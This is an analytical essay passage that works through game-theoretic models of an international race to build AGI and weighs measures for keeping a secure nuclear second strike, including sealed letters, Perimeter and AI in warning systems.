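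## Using models of the AI race and checking their assumptions

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate could also try to build AGI before its rivals do. Several researchers have modelled that race as a game, but they disagree about whether a large enough shared danger would make the players stop, largely because they make different assumptions about what happens to a state that holds back.

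### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. Each chooses between keeping a baseline pace and accelerating while spending less effort on reducing risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. The model assumes that one of them will certainly build AGI first. The winner's payoff is *A* and the loser's is *B*, which is above zero because the loser can still adopt the technology later.

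If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to *f*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as an AI that nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *f* is 0.2 and *c* is 10.

| | Column keeps to baseline | Column accelerates |
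|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **Row accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Row and Column each do better to accelerate, whatever the other does. Both end up with 50 when they could have had 60, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The result changes if *c* is 40.

| | Column keeps to baseline | Column accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Row keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | −4, 44 |
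| **Row accelerates** | 44, −4 | 20, 20 |

Accelerating alone now lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 44, but a country should still accelerate if its rival does, so the game is a stag hunt.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *f*)(*A* − *B*), which here is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain is greater than *c* and a stag hunt when it is smaller. In the second table, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below 40 per cent. If *c* were 1,000, that threshold would be 97.6 per cent.

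The model assumes that both countries agree on the size of *c*. If the United States puts it at 40 and China at 10, China will accelerate no matter what the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, will accelerate too. One government's low estimate of the danger is therefore enough to start the race. Even if the two countries agree on *c*, each needs a way to check what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues doubt that cooperation would last without one.

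In another version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and collect some benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then last even when *c* is only 10, if each country would respond to cheating by accelerating in every later round. Suppose a country gets 5 in each round if both hold back, 3 if both accelerate, and 8 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately. If the chance is 50 per cent, it gains more than it loses, because the race may well end before the other side can respond. An agreement could therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seems close.

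### When the players can sabotage each other

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to a game between the United States and China. In the first version, which is played once, their economies grow fastest if both cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its opponent does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

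As an invented example, suppose each country gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and the other gets 1. An agreement would then need a penalty of more than 2 to make sabotage worse than cooperation when the other country cooperates.

Root next adds "wonder weapons", which a breakthrough in AGI might suddenly make possible. If hopes of such a weapon raised the lone saboteur's payoff from 12 to 30, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

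Root finds that pre-emptive strikes and repeated play also make the competition worse. The result for pre-emption fits Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear. The result for repeated play is more surprising, since repetition can help cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But repetition helps only if a cheater has to face its victim again. If a single success could lead to a weapon that ended the contest, the victim might never get the chance to punish the cheater.

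Cooperation becomes possible in the last version of Root's model, where dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other states build up over time. For instance, a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 18 per cent over ten years. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries can also cooperate once the shared danger is large enough.

The result that sabotage is always the better choice depends on sabotage being effective and fairly safe for the saboteur, and Mazarr's objections to MAIM give reason to doubt both. If sabotage carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that lowered the saboteur's payoff by 300, sabotaging a cooperative rival would be worth 9 instead of 12. Cooperating with that rival would be worth 10, so the game would become a stag hunt.

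The same risk would not be enough to stop a state that expected a gain of 30 from a wonder weapon. If the weapon could also disarm the rival, it would raise the gain and remove much of the risk.

### A catastrophe that strikes both sides

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026). In his model, two states race to deploy AGI, and each decides when to deploy. The game ends when one state deploys, making it the leader and the other the follower.

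Some of Tan's letters already have other meanings here, so the following ones replace them. *W* is the value of the prize, *S* is the follower's share of it, and *a* is the chance that the AI stays under control. If it does not, both states lose *X*. The leader also pays *I* to deploy. The leader's expected payoff is

*a*(1 − *S*)*W* − (1 − *a*)*X* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*aSW* − (1 − *a*)*X*.

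A state deploys as soon as leading becomes better than following. It is indifferent between them when

*a*(1 − *S*)*W* − (1 − *a*)*X* − *I* = *aSW* − (1 − *a*)*X*.

The term (1 − *a*)*X* appears on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is *a*(1 − 2*S*)*W* = *I*, and racing starts when the prize reaches

*W* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*a*).

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this value. It does affect whether deployment is worth its risk compared with a world in which nobody deploys. For that, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires a prize greater than

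(*I* + (1 − *a*)*X*) / ((1 − *S*)*a*).

With *I* = 10, *a* = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *X* = 1,000, states start racing when the prize reaches 12.5, but deployment is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 262.5. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", states race at an expected loss. If the prize is 100, for example, the leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow.

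The petrol stations could face the same problem. Suppose a new fuel would attract every customer, but a leak from either station's tank would burn down both. An owner who is sure the rival will sell the fuel gains no safety by refusing to sell it.

A worse catastrophe widens the range. If *X* rises to 10,000, racing still starts at a prize of 12.5, but deployment is not worth its risk until the prize exceeds 2,512.5. In Proposition 3, Tan subtracts the deployment threshold from the racing threshold, which gives the gap the wrong sign, but his conclusion that the range widens is correct.

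The race also leaves less time for safety research. Tan assumes that *a* rises with that time, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to *a* = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time spent and *λ* is the speed of learning. If *λ* is 0.5 per year and the prize is 100, states would race once *a* reached 0.1, after about two and a half months. Deployment would not be worth its risk until *a* reached 0.918, after about five years. The threshold for a first strike is also 0.918, because the two break-even conditions have the same form when the follower gets no share.

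The danger can speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own chance of controlling the AI at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.79. With *X* at 1,000, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the cost of deployment. It would therefore deploy even if there were no prize for winning. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". Both states can have it at once, although they cannot both be right about whose AI is more likely to stay under control.

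### If the rival might also hold back

The catastrophe cancels out because Tan assumes the rival will deploy. He acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues instead model the choice before the race begins. In their model, the catastrophe also cancels out once the rival accelerates. Accelerating too is then worth 24 more than holding back, whether *c* is 10 or 40.

Tan's formula can allow for a rival that might hold back. Let *y* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state does not. With *S* at 0, waiting is worth −*y*(1 − *a*)*X*, so racing starts at

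*W* = (*I* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *a*)*X*) / *a*.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize at which racing starts if *X* is 1,000 | Prize at which racing starts if *X* is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90 per cent | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| 50 per cent | 137.5 | 1,262.5 |
| 0 | 262.5 | 2,512.5 |

Every row except the first depends on *X*. With the larger catastrophe, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the starting point from 12.5 to 262.5. Tan's result therefore fits states well if they see their rival's deployment as inevitable, but it changes quickly if they have some doubt.

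This also affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", AI disasters that fall short of the worst case. He expects them to do little to slow the race, since they would raise both sides' estimates of *X* without changing who wins the prize. But a disaster that frightened both governments could also make each think the other more likely to stop, and *X* would then affect their decisions.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that a rival will inevitably race. They saw no race between governments in 2025, when state investment in the most advanced AI was fairly small, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also warn that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too.

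In 2026 the two returned to the question with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They still found no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubted that the United States had consistently behaved like a racing state, since it had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

This is reasonable evidence against treating *y* as 1, but it covers only what governments have done so far. Private companies might deploy a dangerous system even if no government decides to race, and a government might change course once AGI looks close.

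### Making the leader pay or share

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a liability that falls only on the leader of the race. A state would put up money before deploying an AI and lose the money if the AI had no independent safety certificate. Tan ties the penalty to the missing certificate because nobody could collect payment after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Tan sets the ideal liability at twice *X*, or 2,000 in this example, because a leader that considers only its own losses ignores the follower's. For the two states together, deployment is worth its risk only if the prize exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − *a*)*X*) / *a*, which is 512.5 here. In Tan's formula the leader loses the liability with probability 1 − *a*, so a liability of 2,000 raises the prize at which racing starts to 512.5. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum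 would help. For example, a liability of 500 would raise that prize from 12.5 to 137.5.

His other proposal is to share the prize. The follower's share would have to be large, because a quarter of the prize would raise the starting point only to 25, whereas about 49 per cent would raise it to 512.5.

Both proposals face the commitment problem. No court above states could collect the liability, and a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share. A follower that could still retaliate would be much better able to enforce the bargain.

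Inspections might help show whether a rival had kept its promises. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both states are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint once they show that one state is close. He therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### Adding retaliation to the race

Nuclear retaliation would also lower only the leader's payoff. Tan's model of the AI race leaves it out, but it is easy to add. Suppose the leader has a 10 per cent chance of suffering retaliation that lowers its payoff by 1,000. The chance would be 10 per cent if, for example, the rival's forces and command had a 50 per cent chance of surviving and the rival then had a 20 per cent chance of using them.

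The expected loss is 100. The follower does not bear it, so it appears on only one side of the equation and does not cancel. With *S* at 0, racing starts when

0.8*W* − 200 − 10 − 100 = −200,

so the starting point is 110 / 0.8 = 137.5. A liability of 500 has the same effect because the leader's expected loss from it is also 100.

| Chance of retaliation | Prize at which racing starts | Prize above which deployment is worth its risk |
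|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 0.1 | 137.5 | 387.5 |
| 0.5 | 637.5 | 887.5 |
| 1 | 1,262.5 | 1,512.5 |

Under mutually assured destruction, retaliation punishes only the side that moves, so a state can avoid it by holding back. But holding back does not protect a state from a shared catastrophe that its rival causes.

Tan's gap stays at 250 in every row, so retaliation does not narrow it. Retaliation makes racing for a small prize unattractive, but states would still race for a larger one, even at an expected loss. With a 0.1 chance of retaliation and a prize of 200, the leader's expected payoff is −150 and the follower's is −200, so each state would still rather lead.

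The extension also treats deployment and attack as the same act. A state could deploy AGI to cure diseases and expand its economy without attacking anyone, and a threat to respond to that with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. Retaliation is much more plausible if the leader uses its AI to disarm or conquer the follower. If 60 of a prize of 100 comes from peaceful uses and 40 from conquest, a secure second strike might remove the 40, but the remaining 60 would still be well above 12.5. Nuclear weapons could therefore deter a state from using AI for conquest without stopping the race to build it.

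### Whether the loser would still have a second strike

Tan rules out retaliation because he expects the leader to dominate the follower in every field. He represents this in his model with a value of *S* close to zero. But the follower's ability to retaliate is separate from its share of the prize. A country could lose nearly all of the economic benefits of AGI and still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

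RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Such an advantage could leave the follower poor for decades, but it would remove the follower's second-strike capability only if the leader could also use it to develop a disarming capability. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any plausible AI could make an attacker confident enough of disarming its opponent.

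Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question an earlier step in the argument, that the winner of the race would get far enough ahead to have a decisive advantage. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The size of the lead would then matter more than being first to AGI.

They give several reasons why a large lead could be hard to get. More data and computing power may bring smaller and smaller improvements, and followers can catch up by training their own models on the leader's outputs. Military strength may depend mostly on large numbers of weapons, which AI cannot produce quickly without better robots. And a state that sees itself falling far behind may sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

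A follower might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to stop the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. They think reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

How much theft helps a follower depends on how fast the leader advances. Suppose a decisive advantage requires a lead of 15 levels, and a follower needs four weeks to steal each new model and put it to use. A leader that advances one level a week will be about four levels ahead, while one that advances a level a day will be 28 ahead, more than enough for a decisive advantage. The follower also needs enough computing power and skill to use the stolen model.

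Rapid progress is therefore the main objection to this part of the argument. AI that designs its own successors might open a large lead before rivals could copy or sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage. This reduces the chance that the leader gains such an advantage, but the follower would suffer the catastrophe too. They do not call any of these considerations conclusive.

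A series of payoff tables shows the effect of the arguments. The numbers rank the outcomes by a state's preference but don't measure how much it prefers one to another.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One state races alone | It holds back while its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
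| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation makes mutual restraint better | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last is a stag hunt. In the third row, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but it has only stopped being strictly dominant, and a cautious government would still have no reason to stop. Their case therefore depends on the claim in the last row that cooperation would make mutual restraint clearly better than winning. Even then, a state that was sure its rival would race should race too.

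In all four rows, a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0. A secure second strike would raise that payoff, because the loser could still protect its territory and government. If the payoff rose to 2 in the third row, a state would do better to hold back when its rival raced, and would do equally well either way when its rival held back. A state confident of its ability to retaliate could then stay out of the race even if it did not trust its rival to do the same.

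## Restoring the ability to retaliate and weighing the risks of each measure

A state that can make its retaliation secure has less reason to race, sabotage or attack. A modest improvement in its defences can be enough to deter a strike, even if retaliation remains uncertain. With the payoffs used so far, lowering the attacker's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the value of a strike from 35 to −20. But most such improvements either alarm the rival or make a mistaken launch more likely.

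### More channels and more weapons

In the earlier example, a second independent command system cut *p* from 0.95 to 0.9025, and a third would cut it to about 0.857. But if the attacker has a 0.93 chance of knowing a flaw that it can exploit in every channel, *p* stays at 0.93 or above no matter how many channels the state adds. One channel that works differently, such as an aircraft carrying printed codes, therefore lowers *p* more than several extra radios that run the same software.

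Each added channel also creates another route for a false order. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of transmitting a false order, ten channels have about a 2 per cent chance over twenty years. Isolated equipment is harder for an attacker to reach but also harder to update when someone finds a flaw. Sharing channels with conventional forces would save money, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it could put nuclear systems at risk in a purely conventional war. An enemy that bombed a shared relay station to stop orders to tanks might seem to be starting a disarming strike.

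More weapons help if orders can reach them. Sending fifteen submarines to sea instead of ten would cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 0.60 to 0.46. The danger is the rival's response, because a warhead accurate enough to destroy a silo can be used to disarm as well as to retaliate. China is on course to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that American worries about this growth helped block an extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

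Dispersing weapons during a crisis can look like preparation for an attack, which adds to the reciprocal fear described earlier. Keeping them dispersed permanently avoids that signal but costs more. Uncrewed submarines or bombers could stay out for months, which might appeal to a country with few of either, but they would have no crew to notice if something went wrong. The general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, especially for nuclear missions.

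### Firing before the warheads land

Missiles in silos cannot be hidden, but the victim can launch them before the attacking warheads arrive. If a strike would otherwise have a 0.95 chance of disarming the victim, and there is a 0.4 chance that the victim will launch on warning, the chance that the strike succeeds, *p*, falls to 0.57.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Real attacks are so rare that almost every peacetime alarm will be false. If a warning system raises one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. A policy of launching on warning therefore depends on people like Petrov to prevent a launch after nearly every alarm.

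In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that American warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. Software that recognised a launch two minutes sooner would give a president two more minutes to think. But developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones.

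People may also trust it too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an experiment in which people monitored instruments with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that were always right. An officer in Petrov's position might likewise be less willing to overrule a more reliable computer.

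Launch on warning is also a poor defence against an attack on command and control, because it needs both working satellites and a working link to the missiles. A state whose submarines can wait before retaliating does not need it. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball's editorial in Arms Control Today, recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

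### Orders written before the war

A government can also decide in advance what its forces should do if they lose contact. One of the first tasks of a new British prime minister is to write four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-missile submarines. Each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) says the crew opens it only after concluding that an enemy has attacked Britain and that no orders are coming. If that never happens, officials destroy the letter unread when the next prime minister takes office.

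In July 2026, Andy Burnham became Britain's sixth prime minister in ten years. That month, Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence held no documents on the options a prime minister has when writing the letters to nuclear submarine captains.

An attacker therefore has to guess what is in the letter, and even a small chance of retaliation can deter. Suppose the attacker has a 0.95 chance of permanently silencing the British government but cannot find the submarine at sea. If there is a 0.3 chance that the letter contains an order to retaliate and the crew obeys it, *p* falls to 0.665 (0.95 × 0.7). Even a 0.04 chance would lower *p* to 0.912, below the 0.918 threshold.

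The letters also leave a few people to make a terrible decision with little information. A cyberattack or an ordinary fault could cut the submarine off, though that alone would not convince the crew that Britain was under nuclear attack. Time protects against error, because a submarine that nobody can find can keep listening for days before anyone opens the safe. However, a prime minister writing in peacetime cannot know who the attacker will be, and the crew may not know either.

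Delegating launch authority to commanders on land is riskier, because they may have only minutes before they lose their weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. Anyone who holds it could misuse it. If twenty commanders each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of launching without good reason, the chance of at least one such launch in twenty years would be about 4 per cent. Requiring two officers to agree would reduce that chance.

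### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once officials had switched it on, it worked in three steps:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership.
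3. If it had no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Schwartz and Horowitz give this account. Others add that the system would have fired rockets to transmit the launch order to the forces. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

An attacker that kills the leaders and cuts their communications has met Perimeter's conditions for releasing the weapons, so it also has to disable Perimeter.

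The two conditions protect against accidents only if their failures are independent. If the sensors wrongly report an explosion once in 100 years, and the link is down 1 per cent of the time, the two errors coincide about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who could fake the readings and cut the link could cause both errors at once. A third state might do this to start a war between its enemies. The attacker might instead break in to switch the system off.

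Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous because, by most accounts, a person in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch. A fully automatic system would launch without that person. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand because new weapons leave so little time to respond.

### Whether the protection is worth the accidents

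Suppose automatic retaliation cuts *p* from 0.95 to 0.6 but adds a 0.5 per cent chance per year of a false launch. The chance of no false launch in twenty years is 0.995²⁰, or about 0.905, so the state has accepted about a 9.5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake over that period.

If a false launch would be as bad for the state as a disarming strike, the system is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of a disarming strike by more than half a percentage point. In peacetime, between states that already deter each other, that chance may be less than half a percentage point even without the system.

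A low *p*, unlike one just below the threshold, leaves a margin for a crisis, when a frightened opponent will accept worse odds. The table compares the measures for an opponent that loses 1,000 if it waits and is attacked.

| Measure | *p* | Value of a strike to the attacker | Chance of being attacked above which it would strike anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 35 | Any |
| Two independent command systems | 0.9025 | −17 | 2 per cent |
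| Sealed letters, with a 0.3 chance of retaliation | 0.665 | −279 | 28 per cent |
| Automatic retaliation | 0.6 | −350 | 35 per cent |

On these invented figures, sealed letters give most of the protection of an automatic system. If they added a 0.02 per cent chance of a false launch each year, the added risk over twenty years would be only 0.4 per cent. But letters are useful only to a state whose weapons will survive until somebody can read the letters. A state with a few missiles at known sites cannot wait for days, so the states with the weakest forces are likely to find the most dangerous measures tempting.

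In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz predicts that the less confident a nuclear-armed state is of its second strike, the more likely it is to accept uses of AI that could increase speed or endurance but reduce reliability. If an attacker's chance of disarming a state, *p*, is only 0.1, a strike is already worth −900 to the attacker. Automation that cut *p* to 0.05 would lower that to −955, which would not change anyone's decision, and the state would still run the 9.5 per cent risk of a false launch.

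He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, while senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. Authoritarian leaders have a further motive to automate, because it makes them less dependent on officers who might join a coup or refuse an order.

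This fits the little evidence there is, but Horowitz acknowledges that armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear systems. Leaders also have a good reason for restraint, since they want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. War games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider suggest that fear can overcome that wish. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that in many of these games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted algorithms to decide on a nuclear launch. Others delegated the decision to officers at missile sites. The games were short and stressful, and players rarely said how the automation would work, so the results are better evidence of the impulse to automate than of what a government would build.

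If Horowitz is right, a state that uses AI to threaten its rivals' weapons makes itself less safe, because its rivals may respond by automating and it would be the target of any false launch. The formula for *p* does not include this risk.

### Automation as a threat

A system built to guarantee retaliation could also support aggression. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader who handed the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage, and tested the idea in three experiments in Britain.

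Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin first gave NATO a vague warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia. He then threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO did so. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, but members of Parliament (MPs) read both. The table shows the effect of automation compared with leaving the decision to Putin.

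| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1 per cent against 38.5) | About 9 percentage points lower |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automatic system strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Those who read about the system also put the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. MPs saw no clear difference in the risk of an accident.

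In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. But the threats became more credible only to the public, not to the MPs, who are closer to the people who would decide. The MPs backed down more often even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are tentative because the sample included only 117 MPs.

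Participants in the experiments were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic launch system was on. In a real crisis, this would be uncertain. Committing to automatic launch works as a deterrent only if the opponent can see the commitment. A government that merely announced such a system might be bluffing, and its opponent could not inspect the software to find out.

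The scenario concerned a threat in support of an invasion, so it provides little evidence about whether automation deters a disarming strike. But the same machine could serve both purposes. A weak state might install one because it fears losing its retaliatory force, and its neighbours would have to prepare for the possibility that it would use the machine to blackmail them.

### Agreements on human control

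In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, President Trump has not rescinded the statement, according to a podcast by Lawfare, a national security law website. Britain and France have made similar statements. Horowitz's list of states that have done so does not include Russia, whose predecessor, the Soviet Union, built Perimeter.

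These are political statements, and Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally renounced automatic launch. The principle is also vague. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, might comply, because a human in a bunker made the final decision. A president who approved a launch based on a false picture produced by an AI system might also comply. Kimball complains that the states have agreed no definitions, rules or means of holding each other to account. He wants a binding commitment and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block any AI action leading towards nuclear escalation. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards.

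None of this would stop one state from attacking another's command system. Nuclear-armed states could address that by pledging not to attack or enter each other's nuclear command networks. The temptation to do so was clear in war games run by Schneider and two colleagues, who gave some players a way into the opponent's nuclear command. Many used it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such access went on to launch a nuclear attack.

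Checking such a pledge would be much harder than counting silos or missiles, because an attacker can hide its program until the day it is used. Promises about automation are also hard to check. Horowitz points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors left. A state that found an intruder in its network might not know who had sent it, and publishing the evidence would show the intruder how to avoid detection next time.

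Suppose secret access to a rival's command system is worth 35 to a state, as in the strike above, and the state would lose 50 if it were caught beforehand. It then gains by breaking the pledge unless the chance of getting caught is above about 41 per cent. A pledge could still do some good if it covered every intrusion, because a state caught inside the network could not excuse itself by saying that it was only spying. But each side would have to give up the intelligence it now hopes to gather there. The pledge would also have to cover bombs, since Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in their 2025 war.

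Perry World House is fairly optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years. It also argues that companies' testing standards are partly public, so governments could refer to them without revealing secrets. The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for sensor networks and missile defences, which take years to build, but weaker for cyberattacks, because a small team could use a new model within days.

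Governments can conduct fail-safe reviews without anyone else's agreement. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear systems for ways they might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines earlier reviews' assumptions that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It recommends that reviews cover the AI that analyses intelligence and suggests targets, as well as launch systems. A review aimed at preventing wrongful launches may miss faults that would block a legitimate one, so a state worried about being disarmed would have to look for both. It would also have to guard the findings closely, since they would show an attacker where its systems are weak.

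Showing that a state can retaliate is easier than proving that its rival has no means of stopping it. A government can let rivals watch by satellite as its submarines leave port, or test a backup radio while foreign listeners monitor it, without revealing where the submarines go or what the messages mean. These measures lower the attacker's own estimate of *p* without requiring anyone to trust a promise.

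### Whether arsenals only buy time

All these measures might eventually fail if the attacker's technology keeps improving. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time. An attacker's doubt about whether a first strike would work protects the state for a while, and the state can use that time to strengthen its forces, which creates more doubt. On this argument, a state without an AI industry eventually loses because it cannot make good use of the time.

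According to the essay, China's AI industry will probably protect the country, but other rivals of the United States have worse prospects. Russia has a huge arsenal, but the essay argues that it has almost no ability to compete in AI and that its economy and armed forces would become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on others, so they are the easiest to disarm or pressure.

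A simple calculation supports part of this. Suppose a state has ten hidden weapons, and an attacker's chance of missing each one starts at 50 per cent and halves every two years. The attacker reaches the 0.918 threshold after about twelve years. Doubling the number of weapons to twenty delays this by only two years. Slowing the attacker's progress works much better. If better hiding and communications made the chance of a miss halve every four years instead, the attacker would take about 24 years to reach the threshold against the original ten weapons.

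But the calculation assumes that the attacker can keep improving without limit. If its chance of missing each weapon could never fall below 2 per cent, its chance of destroying all ten would never rise above about 82 per cent. Several measures that might set such a limit don't require an AI industry, including decoys, covered roads, printed codes and sealed letters. The essay itself mentions cheap camouflage and decoys.

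The essay's historical example is also weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union collapsed partly under economic pressure, without a military defeat, and the essay expects something similar for Russia. The Soviet collapse shows that an arsenal cannot save a political system from decline, but nobody disarmed the Soviet forces first, so it doesn't show that an outside power could have attacked. A state that falls behind in AI may lose its wealth and influence long before it loses its ability to retaliate, if it ever does. In the meantime, it might do something desperate, such as building the huge "salted" bomb the essay mentions, which is designed to spread lasting fallout and could be set off on the state's own territory. Such a bomb would make a disarming strike harder because it wouldn't need a missile to deliver it, but it would put everyone at appalling risk.

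RAND's rideout strategy starts from similar worries but recommends patience. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep its options open. They do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy would require a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In another RAND study, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that even a modest advantage in resilience to AI accidents could compound into a decisive one. If two countries started equally rich and one grew 1 percentage point faster each year because it suffered less from such accidents, it would be about a third richer than the other after 30 years.

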